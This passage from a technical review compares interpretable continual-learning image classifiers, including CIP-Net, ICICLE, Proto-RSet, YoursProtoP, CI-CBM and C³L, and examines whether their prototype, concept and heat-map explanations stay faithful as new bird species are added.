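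The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CIP-Net because the ResNet-34 runs used settings chosen for ConvNeXt-tiny, but it also shows a real difference in how CIP-Net and ICICLE forget. When the task is known, CIP-Net is 22 points better than ICICLE on the first group and slightly worse on each of the others. CIP-Net is the more conservative method, which may suit someone who has already checked the first group's prototypes.

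There are no ResNet-34 results for longer task sequences or for cars, where CIP-Net's published lead is largest. Nobody knows how much of its 35-point lead with 20 tasks would remain with that backbone.

When the task is unknown, the first group's accuracy is almost the same in all three networks. Switching CIP-Net from ResNet-34 to ConvNeXt-tiny adds 9 to 17 points for each later group but only one for the first. Even with ConvNeXt-tiny, accuracy rises from 25% on the first group to 70% on the newest, so normalisation has not removed the bias towards recent tasks, as Di Valerio and colleagues acknowledge. ICICLE reduces this bias by adding constants to the scores for old tasks after training, and a similar correction could be tried on CIP-Net.

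The tables also lack a frozen-network baseline. In ICICLE's experiments, freezing reached 57.0% on the first group with the task unknown, more than twice any figure in that row. A PIP-Net with a frozen ConvNeXt-tiny backbone and new heads for new species would keep every old prototype unchanged. Without that baseline, the ornithologist can't tell what she would gain by letting the backbone change.

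### What happens without each component

Di Valerio and colleagues retrained the ConvNeXt version on four tasks with parts of the method removed. (The text says they used one run for each version and the table says three. The table's error margins suggest three.)

| Version | First group, known | Newest, known | Average, known | First group, unknown | Newest, unknown | Average, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
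| Full CIP-Net | 83% | 82% | 77% | 25% | 70% | 47% |
| No stability term | 14% | 86% | 48% | 0% | 83% | 27% |
| No sparsity loss | 85% | 84% | 81% | 19% | 76% | 50% |
| No decorrelation loss | 72% | 85% | 77% | 9% | 82% | 43% |
| Neither of these two losses | 81% | 84% | 80% | 11% | 82% | 42% |
| No temperature | 83% | 31% | 46% | 83% | 0% | 21% |

The stability term prevents most of the forgetting. Without it, the first group's accuracy drops to 14% even when the network only has to choose among that group's 50 species. Because the head is frozen, this drop must come from large changes in the presence scores it receives. The decorrelation loss mainly protects old species from competition with new ones, since removing it hurts the first group most when the task is unknown.

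The temperature matters because a normalised score can't exceed 1. If one of 200 classes scored 1 and all the others 0, a softmax without a temperature would give the winner a probability of only 1.3%. The classification loss is then nearly the same for a good answer as for a bad one, and the other losses, which hold the old prototypes in place, probably dominate. That would fit the pattern in the table, where the network keeps the first task and hardly learns the later ones.

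Average accuracy is slightly higher without the sparsity loss, but the loss may still be useful because its purpose is to keep explanations short. Di Valerio and colleagues don't report how many prototypes support a prediction with or without it. They found that setting the smaller half of the weights to zero preserved accuracy, and infer that the heads become sparse by themselves. However, this still leaves each class with an average of 384 of the 768 prototypes. Many of these will be absent from any given photograph, but PIP-Net needed only about four for a typical bird.

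### The evidence on drift

The accuracy results give good indirect evidence that CIP-Net's prototypes are fairly stable. Old heads are frozen, so 83% accuracy on the first group after three updates, when the task is known, means the presence scores still separate 50 species well. But each head adds up many presence scores, so other prototypes can offset a loss in one. The scores also record only how strong the best match in the image is, not where it is.

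The direct evidence is more limited. Di Valerio and colleagues conclude from two plots of average activation change that activations stay mostly stable. But the plots include no curve for another method or for CIP-Net without its stability term, so readers have nothing to compare the changes with.

The paper also includes heat maps of selected prototypes on the same photographs after each of the four tasks. Most of these prototypes stay in place. One protected prototype clearly moves, which the paper calls very rare without giving a count. Another example shows a prototype activating on the background. All the stable examples come from the protected group. The design allows unprotected prototypes to change, but no published example shows whether they did.

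Di Valerio and colleagues respond to the background example by noting that a prediction depends on a combination of prototypes, which a user should view together. That is a fair point about the prediction, but it doesn't help with the source claim. Each row of an explanation still pairs one heat map with one set of pictures, and whether those pictures describe that prototype doesn't depend on the other prototypes.

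Di Valerio and colleagues don't compare CIP-Net's IoU with ICICLE's, even though Rymarczyk and colleagues had already published IoU results for ICICLE on the same birds and four-task split. It is therefore unclear whether CIP-Net's heat maps overlap more or less than ICICLE's, which had an IoU of 0.728. Di Valerio and colleagues also report no purity or consistency scores, so it isn't known whether the altered alignment loss made the prototypes less coherent than PIP-Net's.

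### Pictures that need the old photographs

PIP-Net finds the pictures for a prototype by searching the training images after training, and CIP-Net does the same after the last task. If the task is known, CIP-Net searches each task's images separately, so one prototype gets a set of pictures for each task. Otherwise, it searches the entire training set.

An exemplar-free learner would no longer have most of those images. CIP-Net trains without stored images from earlier tasks, but its explanations need them. If the ornithologist's colleague had deleted the photographs of the first 150 species for privacy or licensing reasons, he couldn't produce illustrations like the published ones for those species.

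He could save the best patches at the end of each task, but they would only show what the prototype responded to at that time and could become outdated, like ProtoPNet's source patches. He could also keep the full photographs and run them through the model again. Ten photographs for each of 768 prototypes would mean up to 7,680 selections, and CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs. The same photograph can be selected for several prototypes, but the archive could still contain a large part of the original data. Using only new photographs would avoid the storage, but they can't illustrate parts that the new species lack.

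Searching again gives pictures that describe the current network, but it also makes drift harder to notice. If a wing prototype has turned into a twig prototype, the new search will return twigs, and the explanation will look consistent. Only someone who kept the earlier pictures would know that anything had changed. The prototype gallery in the CIP-Net paper comes from a search after the last task, so it isn't evidence that the prototypes kept their meanings.

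CIP-Net also ranks photographs slightly differently from PIP-Net. It divides each presence score by the length of the photograph's vector of presence scores, then multiplies the result by the class weight. A photograph with a presence score of 0.8 and a vector of length 1 therefore ranks above one with a score of 0.95 and a vector of length 1.5. This favours photographs in which few other prototypes are present, so the strongest response may not be shown. Di Valerio and colleagues also drop patches with a product of 0.01 or less because they found the others more intuitive. The patches shown may therefore look more coherent than the prototype's full range of responses.

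### One channel, several meanings

In ICICLE, a cardinal prototype affects only the cardinal's score. In CIP-Net, old classification heads stay frozen while rare prototypes are free to change, so an old species' score can come to depend on a feature the species never had. Suppose the cardinal has a weight of 4 for a head prototype and 3 for a crest prototype, and crests are rare in the first task. During the next task, the crest channel learns to respond to yellow throats, but the cardinal's weight for it remains 3. A yellow-throated bird with a presence score of 0.9 now adds 0.9 × 3 / 5 = 0.54 to the cardinal's score, where 5 is the norm of the cardinal's weights (before the division by ‖p‖ and the temperature). The explanation lists this contribution under a prototype that used to represent crests.

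The channel might also keep responding to crests but start responding to yellow throats too. Separate pictures for each task would then show crests for one group of birds and throats for another. Those pictures would be accurate, but a user who isn't told the task would see the same prototype stand for two things.

This can affect protected prototypes too. A prototype for red webbed feet may be frequent among the first 50 species and rare among the next 50. As the losses are written, it belongs to both lists. The stability term penalises changes to it, while the tanh loss pushes it to appear in every batch of new photographs. If none of those birds has red feet, the prototype can satisfy the tanh loss only by responding to something else. The stability term has eight times the multiplier, so it may well outweigh the tanh loss, but no experiment has examined these cases. Because of the softmax,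 a free channel that grows stronger at some position in an old photograph can also weaken the protected channels there, and training wouldn't reveal this because the training data contain no old photographs.

Channels probably change meaning more often when more of the pool is already in use. PIP-Net used 495 of its 768 channels when it learned all 200 species together, which would leave unused channels for later tasks. With a thousand species, there would be far fewer. ICICLE avoids the problem by adding prototypes, which take a modest amount of memory.

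Di Valerio and colleagues are aware of part of this. They warn that protecting the wrong proportion of prototypes can blur explanations or lower accuracy, especially over long sequences. They also note that frequent prototypes may represent common backgrounds such as sky or sea, though a sea prototype can help identify seabirds. Because the protection preserves these background prototypes, one that misleads the first version of the network is likely to mislead later versions too. They add that CIP-Net inherits the known weaknesses of prototype networks, including sensitivity to small adversarial changes, and that they tested it only on birds and cars.

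### Follow-up work in 2026

CIP-Net's code is public, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication as of October 2026. *Memory, explainability, and brain alignment* (Proietti, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of CIP-Net's designers, surveys explanation-guided continual-learning methods and presents new self-interpretable networks. It comes from the same group, however.

In April 2026, Javadi and colleagues published a rival interpretable method, a concept-based network that freezes its pretrained backbone. They compared it with ICICLE but did not list CIP-Net among existing methods. With ResNet-34 and the task unknown, their network averaged 62.9%, 65.9% and 66.4% accuracy on CUB with 4, 10 and 20 tasks. Those averages include the early stages of training, so they aren't directly comparable with CIP-Net's final accuracies. Final accuracies for both methods on the same backbone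 would show whether CIP-Net's steep decline comes from changes in its backbone or from competition between its heads.

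## Other ways to keep explanations constant

ICICLE and CIP-Net let the backbone change and penalise some of the resulting damage. A developer could instead preserve either the backbone with its prototypes, the names of the features the network reports, or the heat maps it produces for stored photographs. Researchers have tried all three, partly for purposes other than continual learning. The choice affects how much of the ornithologist's earlier check remains valid.

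### Fixed prototypes and new weights

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish et al., 2025) introduces Proto-RSet, a method for letting users repair a trained ProtoPNet in seconds by changing only its last layer. Without it, a user who finds a prototype that responds to twigs would normally have to ask an engineer to retrain the network, which can take days, and then check the result again.

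A Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose loss stays below a chosen limit. Nobody can compute it for a whole ProtoPNet. With the backbone and prototypes fixed, though, what remains is an ordinary logistic regression from similarities to classes. Gradient descent can find its best weights w*, and close to them the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

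The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how steeply the loss rises when weights change alone or together. The weights that keep the loss under the limit form an ellipsoid around w*. In most of the experiments, the limit was 10% above the lowest loss.

Each prototype connects only to its own class, which keeps H small. With 2,000 prototypes it has four million entries, or 16 megabytes at four bytes each. Connecting every prototype to all 200 classes would take 640 gigabytes. (The paper gives figures eight times as large, apparently because it counts bits as bytes.)

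Removing a prototype means finding a point in the ellipsoid where its weight is zero. Suppose two cardinal prototypes have weights of 2 and 3, the lowest loss is 0.50 and the limit is 0.55. H has 0.04 on its diagonal and 0.03 elsewhere. Setting the first weight to zero raises the loss by ½ × 0.04 × 2² = 0.08, to 0.58, which is over the limit. If the second weight also rises to 4.5, the loss increases by only 0.035, to 0.535, which is within the limit. The second prototype can replace the first because they tend to respond to the same photographs. In one real example, removing a prototype of the least auklet, a small seabird, raised the weight of another from 5.0 to 9.0.

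If the ellipsoid contains no such point, the user learns that the prototype can't be removed without exceeding the limit. A user can also require a prototype to have at least a certain weight. This cuts the ellipsoid into a shape that's harder to compute with, so Proto-RSet applies such requirements after all removals.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on birds, cars and dogs with six backbones each. Computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases. They then removed up to 100 random prototypes one after another, and test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The paper is inconsistent about the simpler alternatives. The text reports that accuracy also held up when they deleted the prototypes outright and re-optimised the remaining weights, but a figure caption reports this only for a different baseline. If the text is right, Proto-RSet improves on outright deletion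 mainly by being faster, and also by warning users when a removal would hurt performance.

For a user study, they pasted a coloured square onto the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. Of the resulting network's 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly represented squares. The study counted 31 online participants, after rejecting 20 others who had found too few of these prototypes or removed too many sound ones. On average they removed 81 prototypes, three times as many as the clear cases. Donnelly and colleagues then applied each participant's choices with four methods:

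| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Weights set to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Last layer retrained with a penalty | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

Bontempelli and colleagues published an earlier method, ProtoPDebug, in 2023. It also lets users mark prototypes to remove or keep, but then retrains the network with extra loss terms that encourage it to follow those choices. Its average result looks good, but the spread of ten points means that some participants ended up with a much worse network. The loss terms also don't guarantee that the network will follow the user's choices. Given the choices of a participant who had found all 27 clear cases, ProtoPDebug still produced 21 prototypes focused on squares. Proto-RSet left seven, all of which this participant had overlooked.

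Donnelly and colleagues tested the warning on a network trained on photographs of skin lesions. They wanted to remove 10 of its 21 prototypes because they showed healthy skin or duplicated others. Removing nine raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, but the tenth triggered Proto-RSet's warning that it had to stay. When they removed it anyway and repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They later added 25 candidate prototypes, chosen from random latent patches of the training images, and could then remove all ten without losing accuracy.

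Prototypes that remain after an edit with Proto-RSet keep exactly the same meaning, because their similarity maps don't change. The edit changes only the weights, and therefore how much the prototypes contribute to a classification. The ornithologist wouldn't have to look at the least auklet's remaining prototypes again, but she should know that one of them now counts almost twice as much.

The promise about accuracy is weaker than the promise about meaning. It covers only the average loss on the training photographs, which the quadratic formula approximates, and a 10% rise in that average could come mostly from one species. Users can also remove only the flaws they can see. Coloured squares are easy to spot, but the compression artefacts in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment left the explanations looking normal.

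Donnelly and colleagues did not test Proto-RSet on new classes, but much of the method would carry over. The colleague who adds 50 species could draw their prototypes from the new photographs, as in the skin experiment, and fit new weights over the fixed backbone. As usual with freezing, the backbone could not adapt to the new species. Fitting the weights for all 200 species also requires similarity scores for the old photographs. These scores don't change while the backbone is fixed, so he could store them and delete the photographs, though the strictest version of the exemplar-free rule would forbid storing even the scores.

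### Splitting a mixed prototype

Michalski and colleagues built YoursProtoP to split PIP-Net prototypes that respond to different things, such as heads in some photographs and wings in others. Deleting such a prototype would throw away useful information about both. Instead, the user sorts the patches that activate it most strongly into two groups. YoursProtoP then copies the prototype's kernel (the weights that produce its channel) and freezes the rest of the network. It trains the original kernel to respond to one group and the copy to the other. An additional loss keeps both kernels' responses below about 0.1 on patches where other prototypes respond strongly. Finally, YoursProtoP gives the two channels new class weights and trains those weights for one epoch.

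A clustering step ranks prototypes as candidates for splitting. It groups each prototype's top patches by feature similarity and puts the prototypes with the most dissimilar groups first. On CUB, splitting ten prototypes raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. On FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

In the user study, 18 people per dataset each inspected ten suggested prototypes. For the birds, they called 92% of these mixed and rated 88% of the splits an improvement, and the task took about six minutes. They were rating splits they had just made, which probably raised the scores. With cats and dogs, participants agreed on only half of the sorting decisions, perhaps because those prototypes mixed more than two things. A split that makes a prototype clearer to one user may therefore not make it clearer to another.

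The prototypes that the user doesn't edit are slightly less protected from change than in Proto-RSet. Their kernels stay frozen, but PIP-Net's softmax makes the channels at each grid position sum to 1. Suppose that at some position the channel to be split has 0.6, an unedited crest channel has 0.3 and the rest have 0.1. Copying the channel to be split adds another 0.6 before the softmax rescales the total to 1, so the crest channel drops to 0.3 / 1.6 = 0.19. The drop is smaller where the crest channel dominates. If it has 0.95 and the channel to be split has 0.03, it drops only to 0.92.

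Untouched prototypes should keep their meaning where they dominate and lose some strength where they overlap with the split one. Training the two kernels can then change this in either direction. Michalski and colleagues report results for the split prototypes and for overall accuracy, which don't show how large the effect on untouched prototypes is. ProtoPDebug offers the least protection because it retrains the network, which can move latent patches away from prototypes that nobody flagged.

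### Fixed words

A concept bottleneck model explains its predictions in words. One of its layers consists of units with names such as "red bill" or "forked tail", and the class score is a weighted sum of their activations. A user can see why the network chose a species by reading how much each named unit contributed. These models could suit continual learning well because a name, unlike a source patch, doesn't depend on old photographs.

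Javadi and colleagues' concept network, CI-CBM, keeps its backbone frozen and learns each new group of classes as follows:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists typical features, surroundings and broader categories for each new class. A filter drops long names, names too close to a class name, and near-duplicates of existing concepts.
2. SigLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, scores how well each new photograph matches each concept name.
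3. A linear layer on top of the backbone learns to reproduce the pattern of these scores, with one unit per concept.
4. A sparse last layer learns how strongly each concept counts for or against each class.

The method doesn't require photographs labeled with concepts, but step 3 can disturb the old units. Javadi and colleagues therefore save the old units' activations on the new photographs before training, then use a distillation loss to keep the updated units' activations correlated with the saved ones. The loss first rescales both sets of activations to the same mean and spread, so there is no penalty for uniform changes, such as a unit's activations for three photographs going from 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 4 and 6. This does little harm, because step 4 retrains the last layer and can adjust its weights. But as in ICICLE, the saved activations still come from the previous version of the network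 and from photographs of new classes only.

The last layer must also learn to separate old classes from new ones without old photographs. CI-CBM uses FeTrIL's stand-ins, made from whichever new class has the most similar mean feature vector:

stand-in = new feature vector − new class mean + old class mean

If the old mean is (0, 1) and the new mean is (2, 1), a new photograph at (2.3, 0.8) gives a stand-in at (0.3, 0.8). The concept layer turns this stand-in into artificial concept scores for the old class, which Javadi and colleagues call pseudo-concepts. The stored means stay correct because the backbone never changes.

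The pseudo-concepts account for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with 20 groups of classes, CI-CBM's average accuracy was 16.9% with neither pseudo-concepts nor distillation, 67.6% with pseudo-concepts alone and 67.8% with both. Distillation alone did not change accuracy, so the main reason to use it must be that it preserves what the concepts mean.

### How far ahead of ICICLE it is

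Javadi and colleagues report that CI-CBM beats ICICLE on the birds by a wide margin:

| Number of tasks | CI-CBM | ICICLE |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.2% | 35.0% |
| 10 | 65.3% | 18.5% |
| 20 | 66.1% | 9.9% |

ICICLE used a ResNet-34 and CI-CBM a ResNet-18, which slightly favours ICICLE, since CI-CBM scored up to 0.7 points higher with a ResNet-34. A larger problem is that only CI-CBM's averages include the early stages of training. When the averages are calculated the same way and the backbone is the same, CI-CBM scores 62.9% with four tasks and one of ICICLE's runs scores 49.4%. This lead of about 13 points is half of what the table suggests. The mismatch in averaging also inflates the leads for 10 and 20 tasks, by an unknown amount.

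CI-CBM also draws on much more outside knowledge than ICICLE, which started from ImageNet features. CI-CBM adds what GPT-3 and SigLIP already contain about birds. When Javadi and colleagues took the concepts from ConceptNet, a general database of facts, instead of GPT-3, accuracy in the shortest bird sequence fell from 62.2% to 27.6%. An ornithologist working with well-documented species could accept this dependence on a language model, but it would be riskier for species that rarely appear in the model's training text.

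IN2, a concept model that Yang, Oikarinen and Weng published in 2024, protects old concepts more strictly by freezing their units. Javadi and colleagues ran it with CI-CBM's backbone and got only 30.5%, 20.1% and 13.6% on the birds. These low accuracies are probably due mainly to the lack of a good substitute for old data, not to the freezing, because IN2's accuracies on CIFAR-100 are within four points of CI-CBM's when CI-CBM runs without pseudo-concepts (41.9% against 38.0% with five tasks, 17.3% against 16.9% with 20).

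Combining frozen old units with pseudo-concepts therefore looks attractive. On a fixed backbone, a frozen unit always gives the same activation for the same photograph. Javadi and colleagues say freezing would limit the model's ability to adapt, but when they made the distillation loss five times as strong, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by at most one point.

### Whether a constant name has a constant meaning

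A concept unit's name is a label, like the source patch beside a prototype, and training can change the unit while the label stays the same. Javadi and colleagues tested how well the labels fit after the last task. They compared each unit's activations on the test images with the scores that CLIP, another image-text model, gives to every concept name. A unit passes if its own name is among the five best matches. On ImageNet-Subset, where the choice was among 979 names, these shares of units passed:

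| Number of tasks | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.3% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 41.6% | 74.9% |
| 20 | 23.6% | 57.7% |

Distillation clearly helps, but with 20 tasks more than two fifths of the units still fail. For the birds, the share of units that passed dropped from 78.9% with four tasks to 49.4% with 20, even though average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 66.1%. If the ornithologist judged by accuracy alone, she would choose the 20-task version, in which about half the names don't fit.

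The mismatch could also have causes other than drift. With 20 tasks, a unit first learns its concept from photographs of only ten species, so many units may never have matched their names. CLIP also makes mistakes. But the distillation loss must account for the gap between the two columns of the table, so at least that much of the mismatch was preventable drift.

Accuracy is also a poor check on concept names for another reason. When Javadi and colleagues added noise as strong as the signal to the concept scores used for training, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by less than one percentage point. Evidently, many poorly defined concepts can separate the classes about as accurately as well-defined ones.

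The explanation also doesn't show where in the image the network found a concept. CI-CBM computes each unit from a feature vector for the whole image, so a unit called "red bill" could respond to the beach where red-billed birds usually stand. A ProtoPNet's heat map is imprecise, but it would give the reader a chance to notice this.

Word labels can be tested without old photographs. A source patch records what one network once responded to, whereas anyone can check at any time, on any pictures, whether a unit labelled "red bill" still responds to red bills. A developer could run this test after every update and warn users about the units that fail.

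### Fixed heat maps

Most image classifiers have neither prototypes nor named units, so researchers explain them with heat maps or other scores calculated after the prediction. These explanations can also drift. In *A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP* (2023), Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues studied SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Replay kept the values stable in feedforward and convolutional networks, but not in fully trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step. Explanations were more stable in recurrent networks with random, untrained internal weights, which fits the pattern that explanations are most stable when the representation is fixed.

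*Remembering for the Right Reasons* (RRR; Ebrahimi et al., 2021) stores a Grad-CAM heat map with each photograph kept for replay and penalises changes to that map during later training. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score to find the image regions that support a class. The penalty keeps the maps of the stored photographs roughly constant, but the maps of all other photographs can still drift. RRR also breaks the exemplar-free rule because it stores photographs.

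To avoid preserving faults already in the stored maps, *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* takes its reference from outside the network. Its method, C³L, asks a language model for visible features of each class, such as a curved beak. SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, then marks these features in each stored photograph. Two loss terms use the marked area:

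- The concept term pushes the heat map towards its maximum at every marked pixel.
- The stability term keeps the background part of the map in the same spatial pattern as when the photograph entered storage, but lets it become weaker.

The heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network so that the pixel values add up to roughly that score. More relevance for the marked area, such as the beak, then leaves less for the background. If the class score is 10 and the marked area's share rises from 60% to 80%, the background's total falls from 4 to 2. The paper treats this as a hypothesis because the sum is only approximate and the loss is computed on rescaled maps.

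The next table gives results for CUB split into ten tasks, with the task unknown and a ResNet-18 backbone. All methods except joint training stored 1,000 photographs, or about five per species. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 64.3% | 14.3 |
| RRR | 72.2% | 9.1 |
| RRR with LRP maps | 73.3% | 8.4 |
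| C³L | 79.7% | 5.3 |
| Joint training | 83.0% | – |

RRR gained only one point when given the same kind of heat map as C³L, so most of C³L's lead comes from the outside reference. With a vision transformer, C³L reached 83.7%, which fell to 73.7% without the concept term and to 78.4% without the stability term. The language and segmentation models give C³L information that the other methods lack, but the paper reports that C³L also outperformed those methods when human annotations of object parts replaced both models.

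C³L's final maps also overlapped more with the birds. With the ResNet-18, their average IoU with the annotated bird segments was 58.8%, compared with 52.6% for RRR. This score is computed after the last task and doesn't measure how far the maps had moved, so a network could score well even if its maps had shifted from the beak to the tail.

The concept term can also discourage the use of good evidence. If the language model lists only body parts for a gull, the loss shifts relevance away from the sea, whether or not the sea is a sensible clue. The stability term reduces this effect by keeping the background's pattern in place, but a misleading twig that was prominent in the stored map will also tend to stay prominent compared with the rest of the background.

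### Why a preserved heat map can mislead

A penalty on changes to a heat map preserves the explanation method's output, but not necessarily what the network does. Suppose the score for a species is 2h + t, where h is how clearly the head shows and t is how clearly a twig shows, and both are 1 in a stored photograph. A simple explanation method multiplies each input by the slope of the score with respect to that input, which gives 2 for the head and 1 for the twig. This is faithful, because hiding the head lowers the score by 2, from 3 to 1.

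Now suppose an update changes the score to h² + t + 1. The slope of h² at h = 1 is 2, so the map still assigns 2 to the head and 1 to the twig, and the score is still 3. But hiding the head now lowers the score only to 2, so the head matters half as much as before. A penalty on changes to the map would miss this, because the map hasn't changed and the penalty would be zero.

Real heat maps are more elaborate, but the same gap exists whenever a separate method calculates the explanation afterwards. Training can widen this gap, because the penalty rewards any change to the network that leaves the map unchanged, including changes that make the map less accurate. ICICLE's penalty has flaws too, but it acts on numbers that the network itself adds up.

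Some evidence suggests that C³L changed more than the network's maps. It trained the network on LRP maps, but the better fit with the birds appeared in Grad-CAM maps, which the training never used. C³L was also more accurate on data with misleading cues, which a change in the maps alone would not explain. On a version of ImageNet with noise added as a false clue, it reached 64.2%, compared with 51.4% for the better of two methods designed for such cases and 31.5% for RRR.

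The ornithologist could test any preserved heat map by covering the highlighted region in her own photographs and recording how far the class score falls, first with the original network and then with the updated one. If the map is the same but the score falls much less with the updated network, the map no longer describes what that network relies on.
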